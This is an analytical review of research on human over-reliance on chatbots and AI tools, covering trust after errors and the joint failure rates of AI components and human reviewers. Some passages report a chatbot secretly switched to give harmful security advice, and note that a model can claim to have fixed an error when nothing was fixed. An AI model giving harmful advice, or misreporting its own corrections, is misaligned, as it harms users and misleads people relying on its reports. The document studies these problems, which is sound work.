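Half of the experiment tested the chatbot's manner. Some participants saw neutral answers, and others saw the same answers rewritten to include emotional words, emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to continue the conversation.

The chatbot's warm tone had no clear effect on how often people checked or how many questions they got right. But when the chatbot was wrong, people who saw the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.9).

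People agreed more with the chatbot's wrong answers when its tone was warm, but they did not become clearly less accurate. Each question had three wrong options, so a person could reject the chatbot's answer and still be wrong. The warm tone may have moved some people from one wrong answer to another. It may also have reduced accuracy by an amount too small for the study to detect.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for correct answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance, so a warm tone may make people more likely to agree in general, which is useful when the chatbot is right. The researchers also describe the effect as subconscious because only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when asked how they decided whether to trust it. This is some evidence, but people may notice a friendly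 tone without thinking it worth mentioning.

### Following wrong answers to reasoning questions

People need another source to check a fact, but they can catch some wrong answers by thinking. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven questions that people can check this way, adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

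In the first experiment, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, 121 people answered the questions alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
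|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot gave correct answers | 71.0% |
| Chatbot gave wrong answers | 31.5% |

People did not consult the chatbot on nearly half of the questions, and the last two rows include those questions. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out.

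The 79.8% figure probably overstates how often the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway, and participants without a chatbot got more than half the questions wrong, so some who followed bad advice would have made the same mistake without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm because it compares randomly assigned groups.

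People with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0% on average compared with 65.3% for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People with higher trust in AI followed wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

Yet access to this unreliable chatbot probably did more good than harm overall. If it was right on a share *p* of the questions, the average accuracy would be:

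71.0% × p + 31.5% × (1 − p)

When *p* is one half, this gives about 51%, above the 45.8% for people working alone. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.36, so a chatbot that is right more than 36% of the time would improve the average score on these questions if people used it the same way. The threshold would be higher on questions that people can usually answer themselves, because good advice would help them less and bad advice would harm their scores more.

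In two further experiments, Shaw and Nave added time pressure, and then payment for correct answers with feedback after each question. People still did worse when the chatbot was wrong, though payment and feedback made them somewhat more likely to reject its mistakes.

### Fewer people admit that they do not know

Someone who cannot check an answer can still decide not to act on it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how a chatbot affects that choice in five experiments with 3,132 people (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*). Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

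The table shows how often people declined. In three of the experiments, some participants won 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing if they declined.

| Experiment | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: prepared wrong answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
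| 3: reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, access to AI reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. When money was at stake, people asked for advice slightly less often and got more answers right, but they were still correct only 17% of the time with AI, compared with 33% without it.

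The fourth experiment is especially relevant to search engines that display AI summaries above their results. Its participants saw the AI's answer whether they wanted it or not, and almost none declined to answer when no money was at stake.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants may not have known this. They won 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering made money on average if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. Someone who had had good experiences with chatbots could reasonably have expected better odds than that. The experiments show that people are more willing to answer when AI suggests an answer, but they don't show that this is usually a mistake. That depends on how often the AI is right and whether it indicates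 when it can't answer reliably.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its test, a set of factual questions in areas such as health, law and business that a model can answer or decline to answer. Many older tests did not penalize wrong answers, and Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that this encouraged developers to build models that attempt every question.

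Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate", which here means the rate of wrong answers when the model fails to give the right one:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answered 95 of 100 questions correctly and gave wrong answers to the other five would have a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 5% of its answers would be wrong.

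In late October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported an improvement in OpenAI's models, from 92% for an earlier model to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The later rise to 59% does not necessarily mean that the newer model guesses more, because Artificial Analysis made the test harder in October by removing questions that had become too easy.

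For a person who cannot check the answer, the share of the answers a model gives that are wrong is a more useful measure. Readers can estimate it from the hallucination rate and the test's net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 48.

| Out of 100 questions (estimates) | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
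|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59 | 65 |
| Wrong | 5 | 17 |
| Declined or partly answered | 37 | 17 |
| Wrong as a share of correct and wrong answers | 7% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly, but about one in five of the answers it gave was wrong, compared with about one in 14 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Users who can check the answers would probably prefer Claude Opus 5.5, because they would get more correct answers and lose only the time spent looking up the wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon may be better for users who will act on an answer without checking it.

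These shares are higher than they would be for everyday questions, because Jackson and colleagues deliberately chose questions that are difficult for leading models. The test measures how accurately a model answers without searching the web, but many chatbots can search before they answer. It also does not include conversations, so a patient cannot tell from a low hallucination rate whether the chatbot will ask where the pain is.

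## Experiments on trust after a chatbot makes an error

Someone who notices a chatbot's mistake may treat its next answer differently. The best-known experiments on how people react to a machine's errors predate today's chatbots and used a statistical forecasting model.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as admissions officers at a business school and predict how well real former students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's predictions turned out, some saw the results of their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on their own next ten predictions or the model's.

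The model's predictions would have earned people an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing their own mistakes, which were usually larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on their own predictions. In three further experiments, people also avoided the model after seeing its results, and in two of these their average error was almost twice the model's.

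Participants also rated their confidence in the model and in themselves from 1 to 5. Confidence in the model averaged 3.0 to 3.2 among people who had not seen its results and 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. Those who had seen the results were about as confident in themselves as in the model, but most people who were equally confident in both still bet on themselves. The ratings alone would have understated how much people avoided the model.

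In an experiment on ranking US states by airline passengers, people with no experience of the model expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen its results expected about 15, and the true figure was 6. Some loss of confidence was therefore justified, but seeing the errors also made people choose worse when deciding whether to rely on the model, because the right choice depended on whether it was better at the task than they were.

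Later research limits this finding. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. This is consistent with the 2015 experiments, in which people who had not seen the model's errors also had more confidence in it than in human forecasts. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Doctors who edit AI drafts have this kind of control, which may keep them using the software after they have seen it fail, whether or not their edits fix its mistakes.

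### Severe errors and late errors

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested which errors reduce trust most. Their AI system labelled images, so the results may not apply to chatbots. The 364 participants played either a military operator looking for threats or a social media moderator protecting teenagers. For each of 14 images, they saw the AI's label, said whether they agreed, and then learned the correct answer.

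Most participants saw the AI make one mistake, on the first image, on the last, or at a random point. The mistake was always a false alarm about something harmless. An earlier group of 117 people had judged which false alarms were severe. At the end, participants answered 12 questions about their trust in the AI on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Average trust | Mistake on first image | Mistake at random point | Mistake on last image | No mistake |
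|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Both groups in the final column saw an AI that made no mistakes, so the 0.14 difference between them suggests how much the averages can vary by chance. Minor mistakes barely affected trust, but a severe mistake on the last image lowered it by about 0.6 points compared with no mistake. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

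The effect of timing is less certain. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no mistake, the evidence that late errors were especially damaging when severe became too weak to rule out chance. Participants also answered the questions right after the last image, while any mistake there was fresh, and they might have felt differently the next day. Freel and colleagues cite conflicting earlier research on robots, in which one study found late errors more damaging and another found severe early errors more damaging.

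Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors did more damage in the military role, because they found significant differences only there. But when they directly tested whether the pattern differed between the two roles, they found no significant difference. With about 23 people in each of the 16 groups, the experiment was too small to establish whether it did.

These results are all self-reported. Participants said whether they agreed with each label, but the paper does not report whether a mistake made them less likely to agree with later labels. Those who saw the mistake last had no later images to judge.

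### Errors by a banking chatbot

*Trust Repair Strategies in Conversational Search* (Omodara, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, reports three experiments on financial chatbots. In the first, 52 people used a chatbot for tasks such as checking a balance and transferring money. The chatbot made five kinds of error by design, and participants rated their trust on a five-point scale.

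| Error | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact, such as an incorrect interest rate | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Ethical error, such as biased advice | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Misunderstood request | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Slow reply | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Bad grammar | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The thesis gives conflicting results on whether factual errors, such as a wrong interest rate, reduce trust more than grammatical mistakes, though it is plausible that people care more about the factual ones. In a separate set of comparisons, trust was one point lower after ethical errors than after factual ones, and did not differ significantly between factual and grammatical errors.

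Repeated errors lowered trust further, until it levelled off at about 3 out of 5. Participants rated their tolerance for mistakes at 2.9 out of 5 on average, and frequent chatbot users were more tolerant. A bank cannot work out from this rating how many errors customers will accept before they stop using its chatbot. Participants had a fixed list of tasks to complete, and the experiment did not measure whether they relied on the chatbot less after an error.

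For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) recorded 15 older adults using Amazon's Alexa at home for four weeks. When participants tried to correct an error, they often failed to fix it and ran into more errors.

### Following advice without trusting it

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) compared what people said about a chatbot with what they did. Fifteen people who were not security professionals used a chatbot to help them set up a Windows computer for working from home. They believed they were testing a new product. After three of the five tasks, the researchers secretly replaced the chatbot with a version trained to give harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters.

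Trust fell after the switch. The researchers classified participants as trusting the original chatbot in 34 of 42 cases (81%) and the harmful one in 11 of 28 (39%). But participants followed the harmful advice in 16 of 30 tasks (53%). The researchers also report that eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some, which would make 20 tasks rather than 16. One participant followed the chatbot's firewall instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness". Another doubted the password advice but still combined the name of someone they knew with their pet's name.

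Participants could not search the internet, and the instructions told them to act on the chatbot's advice. With other sources available, people who distrusted the chatbot might have ignored it more often. However, the method may also understate the gap between trust and behaviour. When someone gave a middle rating of 3, the researchers used that person's comments and actions to decide whether to count it as trust, which makes the two measures agree more than they otherwise would.

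A made-up example shows how trust can fall while reliance on wrong answers stays the same. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. A user notices a serious error, and her trust falls from 4 to 3. The table compares two ways she might treat the next 100 answers, assuming the chatbot is no more accurate than before.

| | Trust | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Difference |
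|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 4 | 72 of 80 (90%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 points |
| After: rejects answers that sound odd | 3 | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0 points |
| After: checks a reliable source | 3 | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 70 points |

If a user rejects answers that sound odd, she may lose eight good answers and still accept every wrong one she would have accepted before, because the wrong ones sound normal. If she checks a reliable source instead, she avoids most of the wrong answers. A questionnaire would record the same fall in trust in both cases.

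### Apologies, explanations and warnings

A company may want to win back its customers' trust after a chatbot makes an error. Regaining trust helps customers only if they also become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which would increase the difference in the last column.

Omodara compared three responses to an error: an apology, an explanation of what went wrong, and a practical remedy such as a credit to the customer's account. The first experiment tested these on the same 52 people, and the third on 168 others. Each person saw only one kind of response.

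| Response | Rated effectiveness, first experiment | Rise in trust, first experiment | Rise in trust, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 4.15 | 1.75 | 1.65 |
| Explanation | 4.92 | 1.53 | 1.30 |
| Remedy | 4.56 | 1.41 | 1.35 |

People in the first experiment rated explanations as most effective, but trust rose most after apologies. The evidence that either works best is weak. In the first experiment, the groups' final levels of trust did not differ significantly. In the third, the overall averages imply that trust rose by 1.10, which is impossible if it rose by at least 1.30 in all three groups.

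Neither experiment had a group that received no response, so they cannot show how much trust would have returned anyway. The chatbot in the first experiment also stopped making deliberate errors after its apology or explanation, and participants may have noticed that it now worked.

Neither experiment measured whether people became better at recognising wrong answers. There is little reason to expect an apology to help, because it contains no information about whether the next answer is right. If an apology makes people more willing to accept answers, it probably does so for right and wrong ones alike.

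An explanation can help if it is true and specific. A customer who learns that the chatbot used last year's interest rates knows to doubt its other answers about interest. But one explanation in the thesis was that the chatbot had made a miscalculation and corrected it. This would encourage people to trust all later calculations, but a language model can generate such an explanation even when nobody has fixed anything.

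Explanations can also make bad advice more convincing. The harmful chatbot tested by Lit and colleagues recommended running several antivirus programs at once, because one might catch what another missed. Some participants accepted this bad advice because the reasoning sounded logical.

Omodara's second experiment tested more directly whether a chatbot's wording helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, though it tested sympathy in the answer itself, not an apology afterwards. The 104 participants read correct and incorrect replies to banking questions and rated how much they trusted the replies. Some replies were neutral, some expressed sympathy, and some used the customer's name and transactions. The figures below are approximate because the thesis does not give all the averages directly, and they are worked out from the differences it reports.

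| Wording | Trust in correct replies | Trust in wrong replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | about 3.06 | 1.96 | about 1.10 |
| Personalised | about 3.29 | 2.90 | about 0.39 |
| Sympathetic | 3.35 | 3.12 | 0.23 |

Sympathy raised trust in correct replies by 0.29 points and trust in wrong ones by 1.16. Participants rated the accuracy of the wrong sympathetic replies at 3.08 out of 5, so many probably did not realise the replies were wrong. Omodara presents the higher trust as an advantage because it helps a chatbot keep its users after an error. But a customer about to spend money that is not in the account would be better off distrusting a wrong reply.

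The participants rated the replies but did not act on them. However, the experiment by Yazan and colleagues recorded people's choices, and it also found that a warm tone made them more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers.

A statement of uncertainty could work better than an apology because it can come before anyone acts on the answer, but none of these experiments compared answers with and without such a statement. Freel and colleagues warned all participants at the start that the AI might not be perfect, so the effect of the warning is unknown. A general warning also applies to every answer, so people cannot use it to decide which ones to check.

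A warning on a particular answer is useful if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and marks 20 of the 100 as uncertain, including 12 of the wrong ones. Then 60% of the marked answers are wrong, compared with 10% of the others, so the user knows which to check first. If the chatbot placed the marks at random, about 20% of each group would be wrong and the marks would be useless. Even good marks could do some harm, because users might check the unmarked answers less carefully and miss the eight wrong ones among them.

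### Errors that nobody notices

An error can reduce people's trust only if they find out about it. Freel and colleagues told participants the correct label after every image, and Dietvorst and colleagues showed them the true result after each practice forecast. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms when they do not see the errors.

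In the cybersecurity study, even the original chatbot, which was supposed to give good advice, told some participants that they could use two antivirus programs together if only one scanned continuously. The researchers consider this inadvisable, but the participants did not question the advice, and the researchers discovered it only when they read the logs.

Participants noticed directions that did not work more readily than unsafe advice. One lost all trust in the chatbot after trying its firewall directions in the wrong program. Another's trust rose from 2 to 3 after the chatbot advised disabling the screen lock, apparently because its directions to the setting were accurate. Users can see immediately whether a button is where the chatbot said, but an unlocked screen may cause harm only months later, or not at all.

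Trust can therefore be higher for a less reliable chatbot. The rate of errors that users notice is:

noticed error rate = actual error rate × share of errors noticed

If one chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and users notice 80% of its errors, they see four errors in every 100 answers. If another is wrong 20% of the time but users notice only 10% of its errors, they see two. People who judge by the errors they notice will trust the second chatbot more, although it makes four times as many errors. Most of the doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients missed errors in the drafts and then said they trusted them.

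Lit and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to bring users' trust closer to a system's reliability by showing them its past performance. But they also cite an experiment in which a model's stated accuracy affected trust much less once people had seen how the model performed. If chatbot users respond the same way, those who have noticed no errors may give little weight to a published error rate.

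## Estimating the reliability of a component and its reviewer together

The joint failure rate, the share of results that are still wrong after review, depends on three rates: how often the component errs, how often the reviewer misses an error, and how often the reviewer makes a correct output wrong. The calculation is simple, but the miss rate is hard to measure.

### Failures per call

Engineers often count a machine's failures per hour of operation. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies one such measure, the mean time between failures, to status data from AI services such as OpenAI's. This works for outages but less well for wrong transcripts, because a recogniser makes no errors while nobody is using it, and a service can run all day without interruption while transcribing sentences that nobody said.

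Hong and colleagues therefore suggest counting calls to the algorithm instead of hours, just as miles are a better measure than days for a driverless car. If an AI scribe gets 5% of notes wrong, a clinic with 20 consultations a day will average one wrong note a day, and a hospital with 200 will average ten. Counting errors per day makes the software look ten times worse at the hospital, even though its error rate per call is the same in both places.

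Calculating a failure rate requires a count of calls as well as failures, and the database of invented citations counts only failures. The rate also depends on what counts as a call. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a task fails, the rate of errors per response, token or hour, and the expected severity of a failure. A figure for one of these can't be used in place of another, a problem that arose in the scribe studies, where one reported errors per sentence and another errors per note.

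### Adding up the triggers

Hong and colleagues also propose a model of where failures come from. Certain events, such as an unfamiliar input or bad data, can trigger a failure but don't always do so. If there are k types of trigger, the failure rate is:

failure rate = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₖpₖ

Here λ is how often a trigger of that type occurs, and p is the chance that it causes a failure. The table applies the model to a speech recogniser in a clinic, using made-up figures.

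| Trigger | Times per consultation | Chance of an error | Errors per consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long pause | 6 | 1% | 0.06 |
| Name of a medicine | 4 | 2% | 0.08 |
| Two people talking at once | 10 | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.19 |

The recogniser makes about one error in every five consultations. In a clinic for people with aphasia, there might be 30 long pauses per consultation instead of six. The same software would then make 0.43 errors per consultation, more than twice as many. A supplier's error rate may therefore not hold for a buyer whose patients speak differently.

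The model also separates two ways to reduce errors. A clinic can make triggers rarer, for example by asking people not to talk over each other, and a developer can make each trigger less likely to cause an error, for example by training the recogniser on silence.

Hong and colleagues' worked example uses a simpler model of how often people had to take over from driverless cars during tests in California, adjusted for the miles driven. They did not fit the full model to a speech or language component. They also warn against the assumption from ordinary software engineering that testing and repair will eventually remove nearly all faults. An AI algorithm may have errors that no amount of testing removes, so a reviewer may always have errors to catch.

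The model can include the reviewer by multiplying the errors in each row by the share that reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers miss 80% of the sentences invented during pauses, 50% of the wrong medicine names and 20% of the errors from overlapping speech. The errors left per consultation are then 0.048, 0.04 and 0.01, or 0.098 in total. Pauses therefore cause the most errors in the final record, even though medicine names cause more in the transcript.

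### The joint failure rate

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let p be the component's error rate, m the reviewer's miss rate, and h the chance that the reviewer spoils a correct output. A final result can be wrong because the component erred and the reviewer missed it, which happens in a share p × m of all cases. It can also be wrong because the component was right and the reviewer introduced an error, which happens in a share (1 − p) × h. No case belongs to both groups, so the shares add up:

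joint failure rate = p × m + (1 − p) × h

If p is 5%, m is 30% and h is 1%, then 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and 15 of them get past the reviewer. The reviewer also introduces errors into an average of 9.5 of the 950 correct outputs. The joint failure rate is therefore 2.45%, and the reviewer causes almost 40% of the remaining errors.

Review does more harm than good if the reviewer spoils more outputs than she corrects. If a component errs in 1% of cases and the reviewer catches half of those errors, review does harm overall when she spoils more than about one in 200 correct outputs. This can happen in practice, since the physicians in Seoul who edited AI-drafted discharge notes slightly lowered the drafts' average correctness score.

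The formula counts every failure equally, so measuring harm requires adding a weight for severity. It also fits only some ways of working with AI. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a person who can only stop the machine, one who takes over its output and finishes the job, and one who goes back and forth with it. The formula suits someone who finishes the job, such as a doctor who edits a draft. In a conversation with a chatbot, the error rate p depends on what the user types as well as on the software. In the Oxford trial, for example, some participants left out relevant symptoms.

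### Why multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer

Multiplying the separate failure rates of a component and its reviewer gives their joint failure rate only if the two fail independently. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) rightly argues that safety depends on how often a person and an AI system both miss the same hazard. But in one of its examples, the person misses 20% of hazards and the AI 40%, and the paper multiplies these to get a joint failure rate of 8%. If the AI missed every hazard that the person missed, the joint rate would be 20%, the same as for the person alone.

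A problem with human review is that some items are hard for both the component and the reviewer. Suppose 90% of items are easy and 10% are hard, and the reviewer never makes a correct output wrong.

| Items | Share of all items | Component's error rate (p) | Reviewer's miss rate (m) | Wrong after review, as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 20% | 0.18% |
| Hard | 10% | 41% | 80% | 3.28% |
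| All | 100% | 5% | 26% | 3.46% |

The 5% and the 26% in the last row are averages over all items. Multiplying them gives 1.3%, but the true rate is 3.46%, more than two and a half times as high. The difference of 2.16 percentage points is the covariance of p and m, which measures how far the two rise and fall together across items:

average of p × m = (average of p) × (average of m) + covariance of p and m

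The reviewer misses 69% of the errors the component makes (3.46 out of 5), because 82% of those errors fall on hard items, where she is more likely to miss them. She would miss 26% if the errors were spread evenly over all items. A manager who tested her by planting errors in randomly chosen items would therefore measure a miss rate of 26% and greatly overestimate how many of the component's errors she catches.

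Tests of the component alone can also hide the hard items. Tan and colleagues distinguish average-case tests from worst-case tests. Both present many variations of an input, such as the same sentence with different grammar. An average-case test takes the mean score over the variations, and a worst-case test takes the lowest. If software handles nine of ten variations of a sentence correctly, it scores 90% on the first test for that sentence and zero on the second. The average-case score helps predict the total number of errors, but the worst-case score gives more warning that some users will get far more errors than others.

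### Inputs that are hard for every stage

In 1994, Rayner, Carter and colleagues measured such a dependence in a system that translated spoken English about air travel into Swedish (*Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems*). Its recogniser handled 789 of 1,001 utterances acceptably, and the next stage, which analysed the sentence, failed on 10.5% of these.

The researchers then gave the analysis stage the correct text of the 212 utterances that the recogniser had got wrong. Even without the recogniser's errors, the analysis failed on 36.3% of these utterances, about 3.5 times the rate for those the recogniser had got right. The utterances themselves must have been harder. The pattern was even stronger among utterances of up to ten words, so sentence length does not explain it. The researchers suggest that all the stages worked best on typical sentences because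 developers had built the stages from similar data.

In this system, the dependence made the overall result better than expected. Multiplying the success rates of the four stages predicted failure on 53.5% of utterances, but the system failed on only 46.2%. This doesn't contradict the example above, because a chain fails if any stage fails, while a reviewed output is wrong only if the component errs and the reviewer misses it. Suppose two stages each fail on 20% of inputs:

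| | Failures are independent | Both fail on the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one stage fails (chain of components) | 36% | 20% |
| Both stages fail (component and reviewer) | 4% | 20% |

When failures coincide, a chain wastes fewer inputs, but a reviewer gives less protection.

Mammography provides evidence about people working with a machine. Software marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray, and a specialist, called a reader, decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers judged 60 cases with the software's marks, and 19 others judged the same cases without them. Half of the cases were cancers, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed.

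| Software's output for the cancer | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| No marks | 21% | 46% |

The readers in the last column never saw the software's output, but they still did much worse on the cancers it had missed, which shows that some cancers were hard for both the software and the readers to detect. The difference between the columns suggests that a missing mark also made readers less likely to recall a patient. A hospital that tested its readers without the software would have estimated that they miss 54% of the unmarked cancers, but readers using the software missed 79%.

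Six of the cancers may have been impossible to see on the images. Excluding those six, readers still recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers with the software (33%) than without it (54%). The researchers did not randomly assign readers to the two groups, which leaves some doubt about the cause. However, *The message matters* cites other experiments in which people missed more cancers with a wrong prompt than with no prompt.

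An average can hide this harm. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, report that earlier studies of mammography software had found a benefit or no effect on average. Their own analysis found that the software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by others. They argue that readers may err not only through carelessness but also by noticing a faint sign and then dismissing it because the software did not mark it.

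A second AI model may be a worse safeguard than a person, because models tend to fail on the same items. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four AI models on telling real images from AI-made ones. The correlation between people's correct answers and a model's was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between two models. If two checkers each err on 10% of items, the share on which both err is:

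0.1 × 0.1 + correlation × 0.1 × 0.9

This gives 1% for independent checkers, 3.7% for a correlation of 0.3 and about 7.8% for a correlation of 0.75. These correlations come from images, so correlations for text may differ.

### Choosing what to improve

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, used the joint failure formula to ask which improvements to mammography software would help most. In their version, p is the chance that the software fails to mark a cancer, m is the chance that the reader then fails to recall the patient, and h is the chance that the reader fails even though the software marked the cancer. The formula can also take this form:

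joint failure rate = h + p × (m − h)

Improving the software reduces only p. Even with perfect software, the joint failure rate would be h unless the readers also changed. If m and h are nearly equal, the reader does about as well after a software failure as after a success, so reducing p barely changes the joint failure rate.

The researchers chose illustrative values of a realistic size:

| Cancers | Share in practice | p | m | h | Joint failure rate |
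|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% | 14.3% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% | 60.5% |
| All | 100% | 10.4% | – | – | 18.9% |

A developer could reduce the software's failures tenfold on either the easy cancers or the difficult ones. Fewer failures on the easy cancers would lower the software's own failure rate from 10.4% to 4.7%, while fewer failures on the difficult ones would lower it only to 6.7%. A buyer who compared only these rates would choose the version improved on easy cancers. But the joint failure rate is 18.7% with that version, hardly better than before, and 17.1% with the other.

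The joint failure rate also depends on the mix of cases. If difficult cancers made up 20% of a trial instead of 10%, the rate would be 23.5%, although neither the software nor the readers were any worse. Strigini and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the rates separately for each class of case, then weighting them by how common each class is in practice. This works only if the cases within a class are about equally hard, since the rates for a class that mixes easy and hard cases would also depend on the mix.

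### Measuring the miss rate

The most direct method is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer corrects, as Biro and Ratwani's team did with AI-drafted replies to patients. The planted errors need to be of the same kinds as the component's own and occur in similar items. A clinic can do this by collecting real errors found in earlier notes and showing them to other reviewers. It must then make sure that no planted error reaches a patient's record.

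A clinic can also have a second person review a sample of the original drafts without seeing the first reviewer's changes. Among the errors the second reviewer finds, the share that the first reviewer missed is an estimate of m. But this estimate is too low if both reviewers find mostly easy errors and miss most of the hard ones. In the example with easy and hard items, 10,000 outputs contain 500 errors. If both reviewers have the same abilities, each finds 154 errors, and 74 of these are the same. The first reviewer missed 80 of the second reviewer's 154, which suggests a miss rate of 52%, but the true rate is 69%.

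An audit against the source, like the one Zhou and colleagues carried out on dictated notes, avoids much of this problem. For an AI scribe, an auditor would need the recording, the AI's draft and the signed note for a random sample of consultations. A clinic that deletes recordings after each visit would have to keep some of them, with the patients' consent.

Audits are expensive, so samples are often small. If 10 of 300 signed notes contain an error, the estimate is 3.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 6%. The auditor can also be wrong about what counts as an error, as in *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. An automatic checker had passed about 2,800 answers, and the researchers had a second AI model judge 50 of them to estimate how many failures the checker had missed. Correcting for missed failures raised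 one language model's estimated failure rate from 0.97% by the main method to 96.0%. The judge had counted sound medical statements as errors if they did not appear in three retrieved passages, and this language model wrote the longest answers. The researchers therefore did not rely on the corrected figures.

Edit counts are much easier to collect, because the software can record them automatically, but they do not measure m. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong. One doctor edits 5% of drafts and corrects every error, and another edits 5% only to change the greeting and corrects none. Their edit counts are the same, but their miss rates are 0% and 100%.

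An edit count is informative mainly when it is close to zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. If 5% of drafts are wrong, the chance that 100 drafts contain no errors is 0.6%, so a doctor who approved all 100 unchanged almost certainly missed at least one error.

### What a run without failures proves

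A test in which nothing goes wrong does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / n

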